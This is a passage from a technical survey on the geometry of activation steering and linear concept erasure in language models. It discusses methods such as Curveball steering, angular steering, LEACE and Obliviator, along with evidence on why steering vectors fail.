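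The method also works for two-dimensional concepts. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5×5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words over it. The model's activations formed a bent sheet that matched the grid. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the predicted position in that direction and had little effect on the other coordinate. Steering along straight paths again made the predicted position jump. In a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, straight paths produced blurred images of the car, while paths along the fitted curve moved the car smoothly up the hill.

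### Curveball steering

Honesty and a desire for power have no known order, unlike weekdays or grid positions. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for such behaviours that uses polynomial kernel PCA and needs only examples with and without the behaviour. Ordinary PCA finds the directions along which data vary most. The polynomial version does the same after adding products of up to two or three coordinates as new coordinates, so that a point (x, y) also has the coordinates x², xy and y². A circle satisfies x² + y² = constant, which is a linear equation in these enlarged coordinates.

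The method computes the difference z between the two class averages in the kernel PCA space, scales it to length one and adds a multiple of it there. But most points in the enlarged space correspond to no activation at all, since the coordinate x² has to equal the square of x. The method therefore uses an approximate inverse. With k(h) for the kernel coordinates of an activation h, and r for the approximate inverse, the steered activation is

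h′ = h + r(k(h) + αz) − r(k(h))

The reconstruction r(k(h)) usually differs from h, and the formula adds the difference back unchanged. This preserves information that the kernel coordinates miss. But if the difference is large, the steered activation is no closer to the fitted surface than the original was.

Raval and colleagues compared the method with adding a difference of class means in two small models. For each of four behaviours, they measured the largest increase in the probability of choosing the matching answer to a two-option question. For four traits, a second language model scored free-form responses from 0 to 100:

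| Increase in | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power-seeking (points of probability) | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement (score) | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
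| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball steering had the larger effect in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight on behaviours. On traits, its effect was larger in three, smaller in four and equal in one. Linear steering's very low scores on behaviours in Phi are suspicious, because it raised the same model's trait scores by 61 to 90 points. Steering strengths in the kernel space and the activation space aren't on a common scale, so the linear method may have needed larger steps on the two-option questions. The table also shows only how far the target moved, so a method could do well on it while changing much else.

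### Does the distortion ratio show curvature?

Raval and colleagues justify the method with a measurement of curvature. For each behaviour, they trained several variational autoencoders, networks that compress an activation into a short latent code z and decode it again. The decoder f gives the latent space a metric, in which the length of a path is roughly the length of the decoded path through activation space. They then computed

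R = (length of the shortest path between z₁ and z₂ in this metric) / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

for 500 random pairs of activations per dataset. Many values were well above 1, and the typical value differed between behaviours. Raval and colleagues conclude that the activation spaces are not Euclidean.

A value of R other than 1 does not show that the activations lie on a curved surface, and neither does a spread of values. The numerator of R is in the units of the activations and the denominator is in the units of the latent codes, so R depends on how the decoder scales the codes. If the decoder multiplies every code by 10, the decoded activations fill a flat space, but R is 10 for every pair. If the decoder is f(z) = (3z₁, z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the two coordinates of a code, the space is still flat, but R ranges from 1 to 3 depending on the direction between the codes.

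Comparisons between behaviours have the same weakness, because each behaviour has its own autoencoders and so its own latent scale. The metric also includes the decoders' uncertainty, which lengthens paths through regions with little data, whether or not the data are curved.

A better test would leave out the uncertainty and divide the length of the shortest path by ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖, the straight-line distance between the decoded activations. This ratio is 1 for every linear decoder and π/2 (about 1.57) for opposite points on a circle of any size.

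Raval and colleagues also tested steering on artificial data from spheres of known curvature. In 72.9% of the settings, Curveball steering came about as close to the target class as linear steering, or closer, and its advantage grew with the curvature. This is direct evidence that the method can follow a curved surface. But the more curved spheres were also smaller, and a linear step of a given length overshoots further on a smaller sphere, so part of the advantage may come from the step size.

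### Angle and length

Other methods assume a shape instead of fitting one. *Angular Steering* (2025) and its successors rotate an activation towards a concept direction and keep its length, so the activation stays on a sphere around the origin. *Angular Steering* rotates only within one plane, to avoid changing features outside it. The usual justification is that the angle encodes the concept, while an unusual length may disrupt the model.

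Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested both parts of this justification on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The concepts were truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, with two datasets for sentiment. Probes trained on activations scaled to length one were almost as accurate as probes trained on the original activations, while probes given only the length were close to chance. For these concepts, the angle carries nearly all the information a linear probe can use.

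To separate the effects of angle and length, they compared methods that reach the same angle. Let s be a concept direction of length one, and v the direction of the part of h orthogonal to s. Spherical steering to a target cosine c gives

h′ = ‖h‖ (c s + √(1 − c²) v)

Suppose h has length 10 and is orthogonal to s, and the target cosine is 0.7. Spherical steering gives h′ a component of 7 along s and shrinks the orthogonal part from 10 to 7.1. Adding 9.8s reaches the same angle but leaves the orthogonal part at 10 and increases the length to 14.

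At low strengths, the two methods behaved similarly. At high strengths, spherical steering raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and lowered accuracy on general knowledge questions far more than the other method did. Aparin and Gaintseva then multiplied the result of spherical steering by a fixed factor. With a target cosine of 0.7, increasing the length by 20% reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the scores for the target concept by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. They didn't try larger increases, so the best length may be greater.

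They suggest that a vector of fixed length has limited capacity, and that strong steering leaves too little capacity for other information. This explanation is doubtful for models that normalise the input to each block, because the shorter and longer vectors point in the same direction and so give the next block the same input after normalisation. Length still matters because the blocks add their outputs to the unnormalised stream, and these additions change the direction of a longer steered vector less. A longer vector may therefore help by limiting how much the later layers' responses to an unusual input affect the final prediction.

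Length also can't explain all the results. Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector to every activation, with and without restoring the original lengths afterward. The two versions again differed only in length, but the model behaved much the same in both.

Keeping an activation's length constant doesn't guarantee that it stays among natural activations. The activations for weekdays may form a loop that occupies a tiny part of the sphere of activations with the same length, and a rotation can move an activation off the loop just as a straight step can. In the Gemma model, the lengths of natural activations varied so much that a single sphere describes them poorly. Angles and lengths also depend on the coordinates, so rotation methods rely on Euclidean geometry as much as adding a probe vector does.

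### Fitted geometry and output geometry

A fitted surface requires recorded activations that cover the concept. Wurgaft and colleagues used 48 to 909 questions with known answers per task, and for letters and ages they also supplied the order. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per behaviour. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) replaces the spline with a surface that an autoencoder learns without labels, but still measures success against the behaviour manifold of Wurgaft and colleagues. The output Fisher matrix and the pullback metric need no such recordings because they follow from the model's weights and the current prompt. Apart from examples for training a probe, they mainly require computation.

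Dual steering and splines also guarantee different things. Dual steering reaches a given probe score with the smallest forward KL divergence, but the theorem doesn't restrict where in activation space the result lies. A spline stays near natural activations by construction, at least where the data are dense, but it guarantees nothing about the predictions between its points or about unrelated tokens. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of general ability as a function of the steering line's distance from natural activations. This assumption is plausible for large steps, but the distance at which the loss begins has to be measured.

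Fitted curves are most useful for concepts with many ordered values, such as dates, ages and positions, for which a single probe direction is inadequate. Output geometry suits concepts with two values and a reliable probe. Refusal and sycophancy fit neither description well. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether such concepts have a geometry that can be inferred from behaviour, and the question does not arise in Curveball steering because it uses only two classes. A surface fitted to activations from texts that never show the target behaviour does not indicate where the activations for that behaviour should lie.

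## Concept erasure

Someone might erase gender from a model that ranks job applications so that the model can't use it. The simplest form of erasure projects out a single direction. This relies on a right angle, so it also seems to assume Euclidean space.

### Linear guardedness

A representation linearly guards a concept if no linear classifier can predict the concept from it with a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This must hold for every loss that is convex in the classifier's output, such as the cross-entropy loss of a logistic probe. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a representation linearly guards a concept exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the concept.

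One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that replacing a classifier's outputs within each class by their average cannot raise a convex loss. For a linear classifier, that average is its output at the class mean, so if all class means are equal, the classifier does no better than a constant. Conversely, if the means differ, starting with the best constant guess and adding a small weight along their difference lowers the cross-entropy loss.

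The restriction to convex losses matters because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose the representation is a single number. For women it is −1 with probability 90% and 9 with probability 10%, and for men the signs are reversed. Both means are zero, so the representation guards gender. Yet the rule "negative means female" is right 90% of the time. A logistic probe can't reduce its loss by using this rule, because the rare errors at 9 and −9 would add too much loss.

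### LEACE

Let Δμ be the difference between the class means of a binary concept. Any linear map that sends Δμ to zero makes the means equal, so there are many ways to guard the concept. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) chooses

r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean and W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance of all the representations. W gives the data equal variance in every direction, and P is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the transformed differences between class means. For a binary concept, the formula becomes

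r(x) = x − Δμ · [w·(x − μ)] / (w·Δμ), where w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Up to scale, w is the Fisher discriminant discussed earlier. LEACE thus uses each kind of direction only in its proper role, measuring the concept with the probe w and subtracting the result along the difference of means Δμ. An orthogonal projection uses Δμ for both steps.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference with four equally likely points, whose second coordinate is the sum of the first coordinate and the concept:

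| Original | Concept | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so Δμ = (0, 2). The orthogonal projection deletes the second coordinate. In LEACE, w is a multiple of (−1, 1), which gives the score x₂ − x₁. This score equals the concept, and LEACE subtracts only it from the second coordinate. Both methods guard the concept, but the average squared change is 2 for the orthogonal projection and 1 for LEACE.

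No affine map that guards the concept has a smaller average squared change than LEACE. The theorem is not restricted to Euclidean length. It covers

E[(r(x) − x)ᵀM(r(x) − x)]

for every fixed positive semidefinite matrix M, with the same solution each time. To see why, choose axes in which M is diagonal. The objective is then a weighted sum with one term per coordinate, and each term depends on its own row of the linear map. The weights don't affect which row is best, so they drop out.

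Applying LEACE and then making an invertible linear change of coordinates gives the same result as doing them in the reverse order, so the objection about assuming Euclidean space doesn't apply to LEACE. Orthogonal projection does depend on the coordinates. In the coordinates (x₁, x₂ − x₁), projecting Δμ out of the four points would give exactly the LEACE result.

LEACE can lengthen activations, and when Belrose and colleagues applied it at every layer of a network, the lengths sometimes grew without limit. They now mix LEACE with an orthogonal projection wherever LEACE would increase the total variance. The mixture still prevents linear classifiers from recovering the concept, but unlike LEACE alone, it depends on the choice of coordinates.

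### Least-squares steering

Representation Surgery, the fitted affine map in the FishBack comparison, treats steering as a similar problem. It looks for the affine map that makes one class's activations resemble another's with the smallest average squared change.

If only the class means have to match, adding the difference of means Δμ to every activation of the first class minimizes the average squared change. This holds for any fixed inner product, because the average squared change can't be smaller than the squared length of the average change, and a constant shift attains that minimum.

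Representation Surgery can also match the covariances of the two classes. The best map then generally depends on the inner product, so assuming Euclidean length can change the result. With or without covariance matching, a small squared change doesn't guarantee a small side effect, as the FishBack comparison showed.

### Why the smallest edit may not change the output least

Belrose and colleagues suggest that one can regard M as a local approximation to any divergence, including KL. But their theorem requires the same M for every representation, whereas the output Fisher matrix H varies with context.

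Suppose the four points are final representations and the output layer has two tokens with vectors (0, 0) and (0, 3). The second token has probability σ(3x₂), which is 99.8% at (1, 2) and 50% at (1, 0). The only nonzero entry of H is 0.022 at (1, 2) and 2.25 at (1, 0), so the same small step in x₂ changes the output about 100 times as much at (1, 0).

These two points differ by exactly Δμ, so every affine map that guards the concept must send them to a single point. LEACE sends them to their midpoint, (1, 1). The smallest average forward KL divergence instead requires the average of the two probabilities, 74.9%, which corresponds to the point (1, 0.36). The other two points behave in the same way with the signs reversed:

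| | Average squared change | Second token's probability at the merged point | Average forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEACE | 1.00 | 95.3% | 0.447 |
| Affine map with the lowest forward KL | 1.40 | 74.9% | 0.208 |

LEACE moves the representations less than the other solution but changes the predictions more than twice as much. The two solutions are the midpoints in λ and φ from the earlier discussion of interpolation.

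INLP, RLACE and LEACE all compute their edits without using the KL divergence between the model's original and edited output distributions. A method that minimised this divergence would need the model's prediction for each training context, so its solution would depend on the output layer as well as the representations.

### How a softmax can recover an erased concept

Earlier work argued that erasing gender from λ prevents the unchanged output layer from recovering it, because that layer is linear. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, show that this argument works only in a restricted case with two outputs. They call a representation log-linearly guarded if the best logistic probe lowers the cross-entropy loss by less than a small ε compared with a constant guess.

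Their positive result is about a downstream classifier with two labels, such as positive and negative sentiment. It has four steps:

1. The concept has two values, and the label depends only on which side of a hyperplane the representation lies.
2. The attackers' classifiers are equally coarse. Each gives the concept a probability of either δ or 1 − δ, depending on the side of a hyperplane.
3. An attacker who sees only the label can assign one of these probabilities to each label. As a function of the representation, the attacker's rule still depends on a single hyperplane, so it belongs to the class in step 2.
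4. If no classifier in that class can gain ε from the representation, no attacker in the class can gain ε from the label.

The second step is a strong assumption. In the earlier example with the values −1 and 9, the class means are equal, so no ordinary logistic probe can gain anything. But a downstream label that records whether the number is negative still predicts gender with 90% accuracy. The theorem therefore requires more than equal class means, which is all that LEACE guarantees. The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the coarse classifiers in step 2 could already use the representation.

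Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version based on accuracy. If the two values of the concept are equally common and no linear classifier beats chance by more than ε, the frequency of either label can differ between the groups by at most 2ε.

With more than two labels, the protection can fail completely. The logits are linear in the representation, so their averages are still the same for both groups, but the softmax exponentiates them. Ravfogel and colleagues use a construction with four clusters, which works with just four points. Let the representations for women be (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for men (−1, 1) and (1, −1), all equally likely. Both class means are (0, 0), so the representation guards gender. Now add an output layer with four tokens whose vectors point to the same four corners:

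| Representation | Gender | A: (1, 1) | B: (−1, 1) | C: (−1, −1) | D: (1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | female | 77.6% | 10.5% | 1.4% | 10.5% |
| (−1, −1) | female | 1.4% | 10.5% | 77.6% | 10.5% |
| (−1, 1) | male | 10.5% | 77.6% | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| (1, −1) | male | 10.5% | 1.4% | 10.5% | 77.6% |

Tokens A and C together have 79% of the probability for women and 21% for men. The logit of A averages zero in both groups, because it is 2 in one case and −2 in the other for women, and 0 in both cases for men. But softmax uses the exponential of the logit, which averages 3.76 for women and 1 for men, so the token probabilities still depend on gender. If the token vectors are three times as long, the most likely token has a probability of 99.5%, and gender can almost always be inferred from a single sampled token.

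The general theorem assumes that hyperplanes divide the space into regions, each containing only one value of the concept. A softmax with enough labels and long enough vectors then identifies the region almost perfectly, and a second linear classifier can map each region to its concept value.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a classifier's output can reveal gender after gender has been linearly erased from the representations. They used RLACE to erase gender from BERT's final representations of short biographies, then trained two classifiers together. The first assigned one of several labels to each biography, and the second predicted gender from that label alone. Between four and eight labels were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. However, the labels were trained to reveal gender and need not correspond to any meaningful category. The experiment therefore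 shows that an output layer can reveal gender after erasure, but not that ordinary training would produce such a layer.

Belrose and colleagues provide some evidence about the effect of ordinary training after erasure. They used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of the same kind of biographies, which reduced the accuracy of logistic probes for gender to chance. For a classifier trained to predict professions before the erasure, the typical difference between success rates for men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the difference rose to 0.158. Retraining thus undid about two thirds of the improvement in fairness, even though it wasn't aimed at recovering gender.

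A language model has far more tokens than the eight that sufficed for BERT, so it has enough outputs for recovery. Recovery also requires its token vectors to lie in suitable positions, which has to be tested empirically.

### Decodable information and information in use

A probe may decode a concept that the model does not use. The four-token model shows that an output can also depend on a concept that no linear probe finds. Testing whether a model uses a concept therefore requires measuring its outputs.

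*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with the model's own word probabilities. It splits each representation into a component in a concept subspace, which is one-dimensional for a binary concept, and a component orthogonal to that subspace.

Simply measuring what the orthogonal component reveals would be misleading. If a text uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, the choice of verb reveals the grammatical number, even after perfect erasure of number itself. Guerner and colleagues therefore combine concept components and orthogonal components from different contexts at random, which breaks such correlations. They then compute four ratios, each ideally 1:

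- Erasure is the share of information about the concept that disappears when only the orthogonal component remains informative.
- Encapsulation is the share of that information that the concept component provides alone.
- Containment is 1 minus the share of other information about the next word that the concept component provides.
- Stability is the share of that other information that the orthogonal component preserves.

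They used LEACE to find the subspaces for the number of English verbs and the gender of French adjectives:

| Concept | Model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verb number | GPT-2 Large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Verb number | Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Adjective gender | French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Average over all concepts and models | | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

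Stability can exceed 1 because its numerator comes from the random combinations and its denominator from natural ones. The averages include sentiment about a restaurant's food, service, noise and ambience, for which erasure ranged from 0.29 to 0.84 and encapsulation from 0.09 to 0.97.

For verb number, the erasure leaves other information almost intact, but the output still depends somewhat on number. Guerner and colleagues can't tell whether this is because correlations in the data led LEACE to choose an imperfect direction or because the models encode part of the concept nonlinearly. Their framework also defines the rest of the representation as the part orthogonal to the concept subspace, so the ratios depend on the coordinates in a way that LEACE doesn't.

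They then replaced the concept component with one from contexts of the chosen number. Both English models gave a higher probability to the verb form matching that number almost as often as the unmodified models did to the correct form. The same intervention failed for French gender, which they attribute to the weaker French model. The test compares only two forms of one verb, so it would not detect any probability that moved to other words.

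Erasing a concept at a single layer can also show where a network uses it. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, the model's predictions changed little up to layer 8 and most at layer 11. Linear probes, however, predict parts of speech most accurately from earlier layers. The older method INLP had its greatest effect at layer 6, but it removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, so its effect may have come largely from removing other information.

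They also erased parts of speech at every layer of seven language models. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte for four of them. SAL is an orthogonal projection that also guards the concept, and the last column is the loss from guessing tokens by their overall frequency:

| Model | Unmodified | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
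| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, and that LEACE does less collateral damage than SAL. The comparison with random erasure supports this, but missing information can't fully explain the result for Pythia 6.9B. After LEACE, that model predicts worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies, which require no information about the context. The edited activations probably also disrupt the later layers, even though each edit is the smallest possible in the least-squares sense.

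### What nonlinear attackers recover

When a concept is linearly guarded, the representations have the same mean for every value of the concept, but the rest of their distribution is unconstrained, so a small neural network can often still decode the concept. One response is to map the representations into a larger space of nonlinear features and erase the concept linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in those features.

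Their method, Obliviator, aims for full statistical independence. It uses a measure called HSIC, which adds up the squared strengths of the relationships that smooth nonlinear functions can find between two variables. With suitable functions, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent. Obliviator alternates between two steps:

1. It trains an encoder to reduce the HSIC between its output and the unwanted concept, while keeping the output informative about the original representation and, if labels are available, about the task.
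2. It selects nonlinear features of the encoder's output that carry this useful information and don't correlate with the concept. These features are the input for the next round.

Akbari and colleagues attacked the results with several nonlinear classifiers and recorded the highest accuracy. Obliviator brought it close to chance. The best of the five earlier methods they tested, some of them nonlinear, left the attackers well above chance:

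| BERT representations | Gender in biographies | Race in posts labelled for sentiment | Race in posts labelled for mentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned, erasure with task labels | 14 points | 13 points | 12 points |
| Not fine-tuned, erasure without task labels | 8 points | 9 points | 12 points |

Obliviator reduced task accuracy by varying amounts, which the paper reports mostly as curves. With task labels, it removed race from the social media posts with little loss of accuracy. The loss was larger without task labels, and it also grew when race and sentiment were more strongly associated in the training sample. For biographies, the loss was smaller with representations from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model than with BERT, so it depends partly on how a model arranges the information.

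These results come from classifiers trained on the erased features. Obliviator replaces the representation with new features, which a language model's original output layer couldn't use, and its objective doesn't include the output KL. The experiments therefore measure how much information an attacker can recover, but not whether a language model would still use it.

### Leakage within a task

When the concept and the task are associated, some of the damage from erasure is unavoidable, even if the erasure is linear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes global guardedness, where the two groups have equal means overall, from guardedness within each value of the task label. It proves that a representation can't have both kinds of guardedness and still keep linear information about the task.

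Suppose the task label is present in 80% of one group and 20% of the other, and the two groups have equal mean representations among examples with the label and also among examples without it. Let d be the difference between the mean representations with and without the label. The overall group means then differ by (0.80 − 0.20)d = 0.6d. Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so d must be zero, and linear classifiers can no longer predict the task label.

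The same argument applies to next-token prediction. Suppose "nurse" is a more common next word in texts about women. Erasing gender globally then either removes the representation's linear information about whether the next word is "nurse", or leaves linear differences between texts about women and men among those followed by "nurse" or among the rest. Remaining differences of this kind may also help explain why the retrained profession classifier again treated men and women in the same profession differently.

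He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that removes the group differences only within each value of the task label. By design, it leaves in whatever the label reveals about the group. In the example with 80% and 20%, someone who knows only the label can already distinguish the two groups with an AUROC of 0.8.

The experiments used image models rather than language models. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, information about the unwanted attribute remained within the task classes after ordinary LEACE, for all four models. In chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the unwanted attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment. After LEACE, an attacker who used only the representations did worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so the erasure looked successful, but tubes were still detectable among patients with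 the same diagnosis. The new variant recovered most of the task performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and its leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

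## Whether geometry explains unreliable steering

Park and colleagues blame the brittleness of linear methods on the geometry those methods assume. This explains unreliable steering only if linear steering is unreliable, the mistaken geometry predicts where it fails, and correcting the geometry removes the failures. There is good evidence that steering is unreliable. Whether the other two conditions hold depends on the kind of failure. Steering can push the target concept the wrong way, and it can disturb everything else. The output geometry discussed in earlier sections mostly concerns the second kind.

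### How often steering goes the wrong way

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets. Each dataset covers one behaviour, such as preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones. Each question has one answer that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't. The steering vector was the difference between the mean layer-13 activations for matching and non-matching answers, computed from 250 questions. Braun then measured how much steering changed the log-odds of the matching answer against the other on 500 new questions.

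Steering raised these log-odds on average across all datasets with each of seven types of training prompt. But it lowered them on 29% to 43% of the questions, depending on the prompt type. In the six datasets that responded best, the share was 9.5% to 22.5%. In the six that responded worst, it was around half, roughly what one would expect from a vector unrelated to the behaviour. In a shorter paper on the same experiments, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) expect similar results for other methods that add a fixed vector, but are unsure about methods that use projection matrices.

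Excessive steering strength probably doesn't explain the unreliability here. Braun added each vector once, without rescaling it, which moves the average activation for the non-matching answer exactly onto the average for the matching one.

The softmax can't explain the wrong-way shifts either, because log-odds are linear in λ. A fixed vector added to λ changes the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" by the same amount on every question, so if the matching answer is "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the rest, it helps on one half and hurts on the other. Steering at layer 13 can do better only because the later layers turn the same vector into different changes for different questions. Braun cites Tan and colleagues (2024), who traced part of the unreliability to models' preferences for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B".

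For a small step v, the log-odds change by q·v, where q is the gradient of the log-odds at the given question. Steering goes the wrong way wherever q·v is negative. This condition contains no metric, so a metric can affect the outcome only by changing which vector is chosen. Methods that compute a new direction for each prompt avoid wrong-way shifts when the steps are small, but so does a plain step along q, which doesn't require a Fisher matrix.

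### What predicts the failures

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict how reliably steering works. For each training question, Braun subtracts the activation with the other answer from the activation with the matching answer, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. The first predictor is how well the differences agree in direction. Steering had larger effects and went the wrong way less often when the individual differences had a high cosine with their average. The second predictor is how well the two classes of activations separate along the steering vector, measured as the distance between their means relative to their spread.

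The individual differences were typically about twice as long as their average in the most steerable datasets, and over four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all differences in a dataset have the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector is the inverse of this ratio, which is about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable.

Agreement among the differences is linked to effect size partly because scattered differences cancel when averaged, which leaves a shorter vector and a weaker effect. But shortening a vector doesn't change the sign of q·v, so cancellation alone can't explain why scattered differences also predict more shifts in the wrong direction.

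Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They defined steerability as the slope of the average log-odds against steering strength. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

‖Δμ‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

which divides the squared distance between the class means by the total variance within the two classes. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. The correlation was 0.69 to 0.82 within single models, and 0.74 after they removed average differences between datasets or between layers. More elaborate descriptions of the activations' shape did worse. An estimate of the number of dimensions that the activation differences occupy had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.39.

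The geometry of the training activations, measured with Euclidean lengths and cosines, therefore does predict steering failure. Neither study uses the output Fisher matrix, so a signal-to-noise ratio that predicts failure well is not evidence that steering fails because it ignores the softmax.

Scattered differences could mean that the training data give a poor estimate of the concept's direction, or that the concept has no single direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai favour the first explanation, based on tests with artificial activations that each combined a known concept direction with a random selection of other features. The cosine between the recovered and true directions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio, but only −0.33 with the number of other active features and almost zero with the overlap between features. However, every artificial dataset was built with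 one true direction, so the test couldn't have revealed a concept without one.

Braun favours the other explanation, that some behaviours have no single direction. Too few examples can't be the main problem in those datasets, because vectors from 150 questions mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors from 500. Adding instructions and worked examples to the training prompts made the activation differences agree more closely, but steering became no more reliable. This is evidence against the idea that agreement makes steering reliable. An instruction that appears in every prompt can add the same component to every difference, whether or not that component affects the behaviour.

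The seven prompt types produced vectors with cosines as low as 0.07, but their success across datasets was strongly correlated, with many coefficients above 0.8. Braun interprets the vectors as different linear approximations of one nonlinear representation. Another possibility is that they differ mainly in directions that have little effect on the output. The pullback metric measures differences by their effect on the output, so applying it to these vectors could help decide between the two explanations and would be more relevant than comparing cosines again.

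Braun also trained classifiers to separate the two classes. These succeeded even in datasets where steering worked badly, although with a smaller margin. But Braun trained and evaluated them on the same 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions. With fewer activations than dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, so this result doesn't establish that those datasets have a usable concept direction.

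### The effect of too much strength

Strength explains a different set of failures. In the idealised model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the strength α increases. General performance gets worse at the same time. They measure it by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the true next token, which for small α rises by

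ΔCE ≈ ½ α² E[Var(M)]

M(y) is token y's score v·γ_y, up to a constant, where v is the difference of class means. The variance is over tokens drawn from the model's predicted distribution, and the outer average is over contexts.

This is the quadratic KL formula again, because the variance of the scores is vᵀHv. Since the idealised model starts with perfect predictions, its increase in cross-entropy is exactly the average forward KL divergence from the unsteered model. Doubling a small steering strength therefore quadruples the increase. The output Fisher matrix correctly describes this increase, but every vector that changes the predictions causes one, including a vector chosen using a better metric.

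Normalisation makes real transformers depart from the quadratic formula at large strengths. The later blocks normalise their inputs, so what they add to the residual stream stays bounded while αv keeps growing. The final normalisation then removes the overall length. For example, if an activation of length 10 is orthogonal to a steering vector v of length 1, and we ignore the later blocks, the steered activation has a cosine of 0.71 with v at α = 10 and 0.995 at α = 100. In the limit, every prompt leads to the same λ and next-token distribution, so the cross-entropy stops rising.

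Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. Across eleven models, it rose on both sides of α = 0 in a U shape and levelled off at large strengths, as predicted. In 32 sampled responses to each of 12 prompts, the concept's presence mostly followed the predicted S-shape. The exceptions included the drift towards punctuation described earlier. In such cases steering fails because the vector overwhelms the prompt, and a correct concept direction wouldn't prevent that.

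They suggest choosing the strength in two steps. The first is to find the largest strength at which the predictions still depend on the prompt and don't collapse onto a few tokens. The second is to maximise the concept's presence within that range, subject to a limit on the cross-entropy. Their theory also implies that the best strength varies between prompts, because each token's probability peaks at a different strength in each context. So using a single strength for all prompts is a compromise even if the direction is perfect.

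### Removing the sharp directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, tried to repair steering vectors by correcting their geometry. They chose a token that would begin the desired response, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined the loss as its negative log-probability after steering. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector, averaged over 12 prompts. In the notation used so far, it is

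H_steer = α² E[G + C], where C = Σ_y (P(y) − 1[y = target]) ∇²z_y

G is the pullback metric, z_y is token y's logit as a function of the steered activation, and 1[y = target] equals 1 for the target token and 0 for all others.

The output Fisher matrix H describes steps in λ for one context and does not depend on a target. The steering Hessian describes steps at an earlier layer, averages over prompts and depends on the target through C, which can make some eigenvalues negative. If one steers λ itself, the logits are linear in the step, so C is zero and the steering Hessian reduces to α²E[H]. Azizi and colleagues state that the G term typically dominates. But people often want to steer toward an improbable target, and the target's weight in C is then close to −1.

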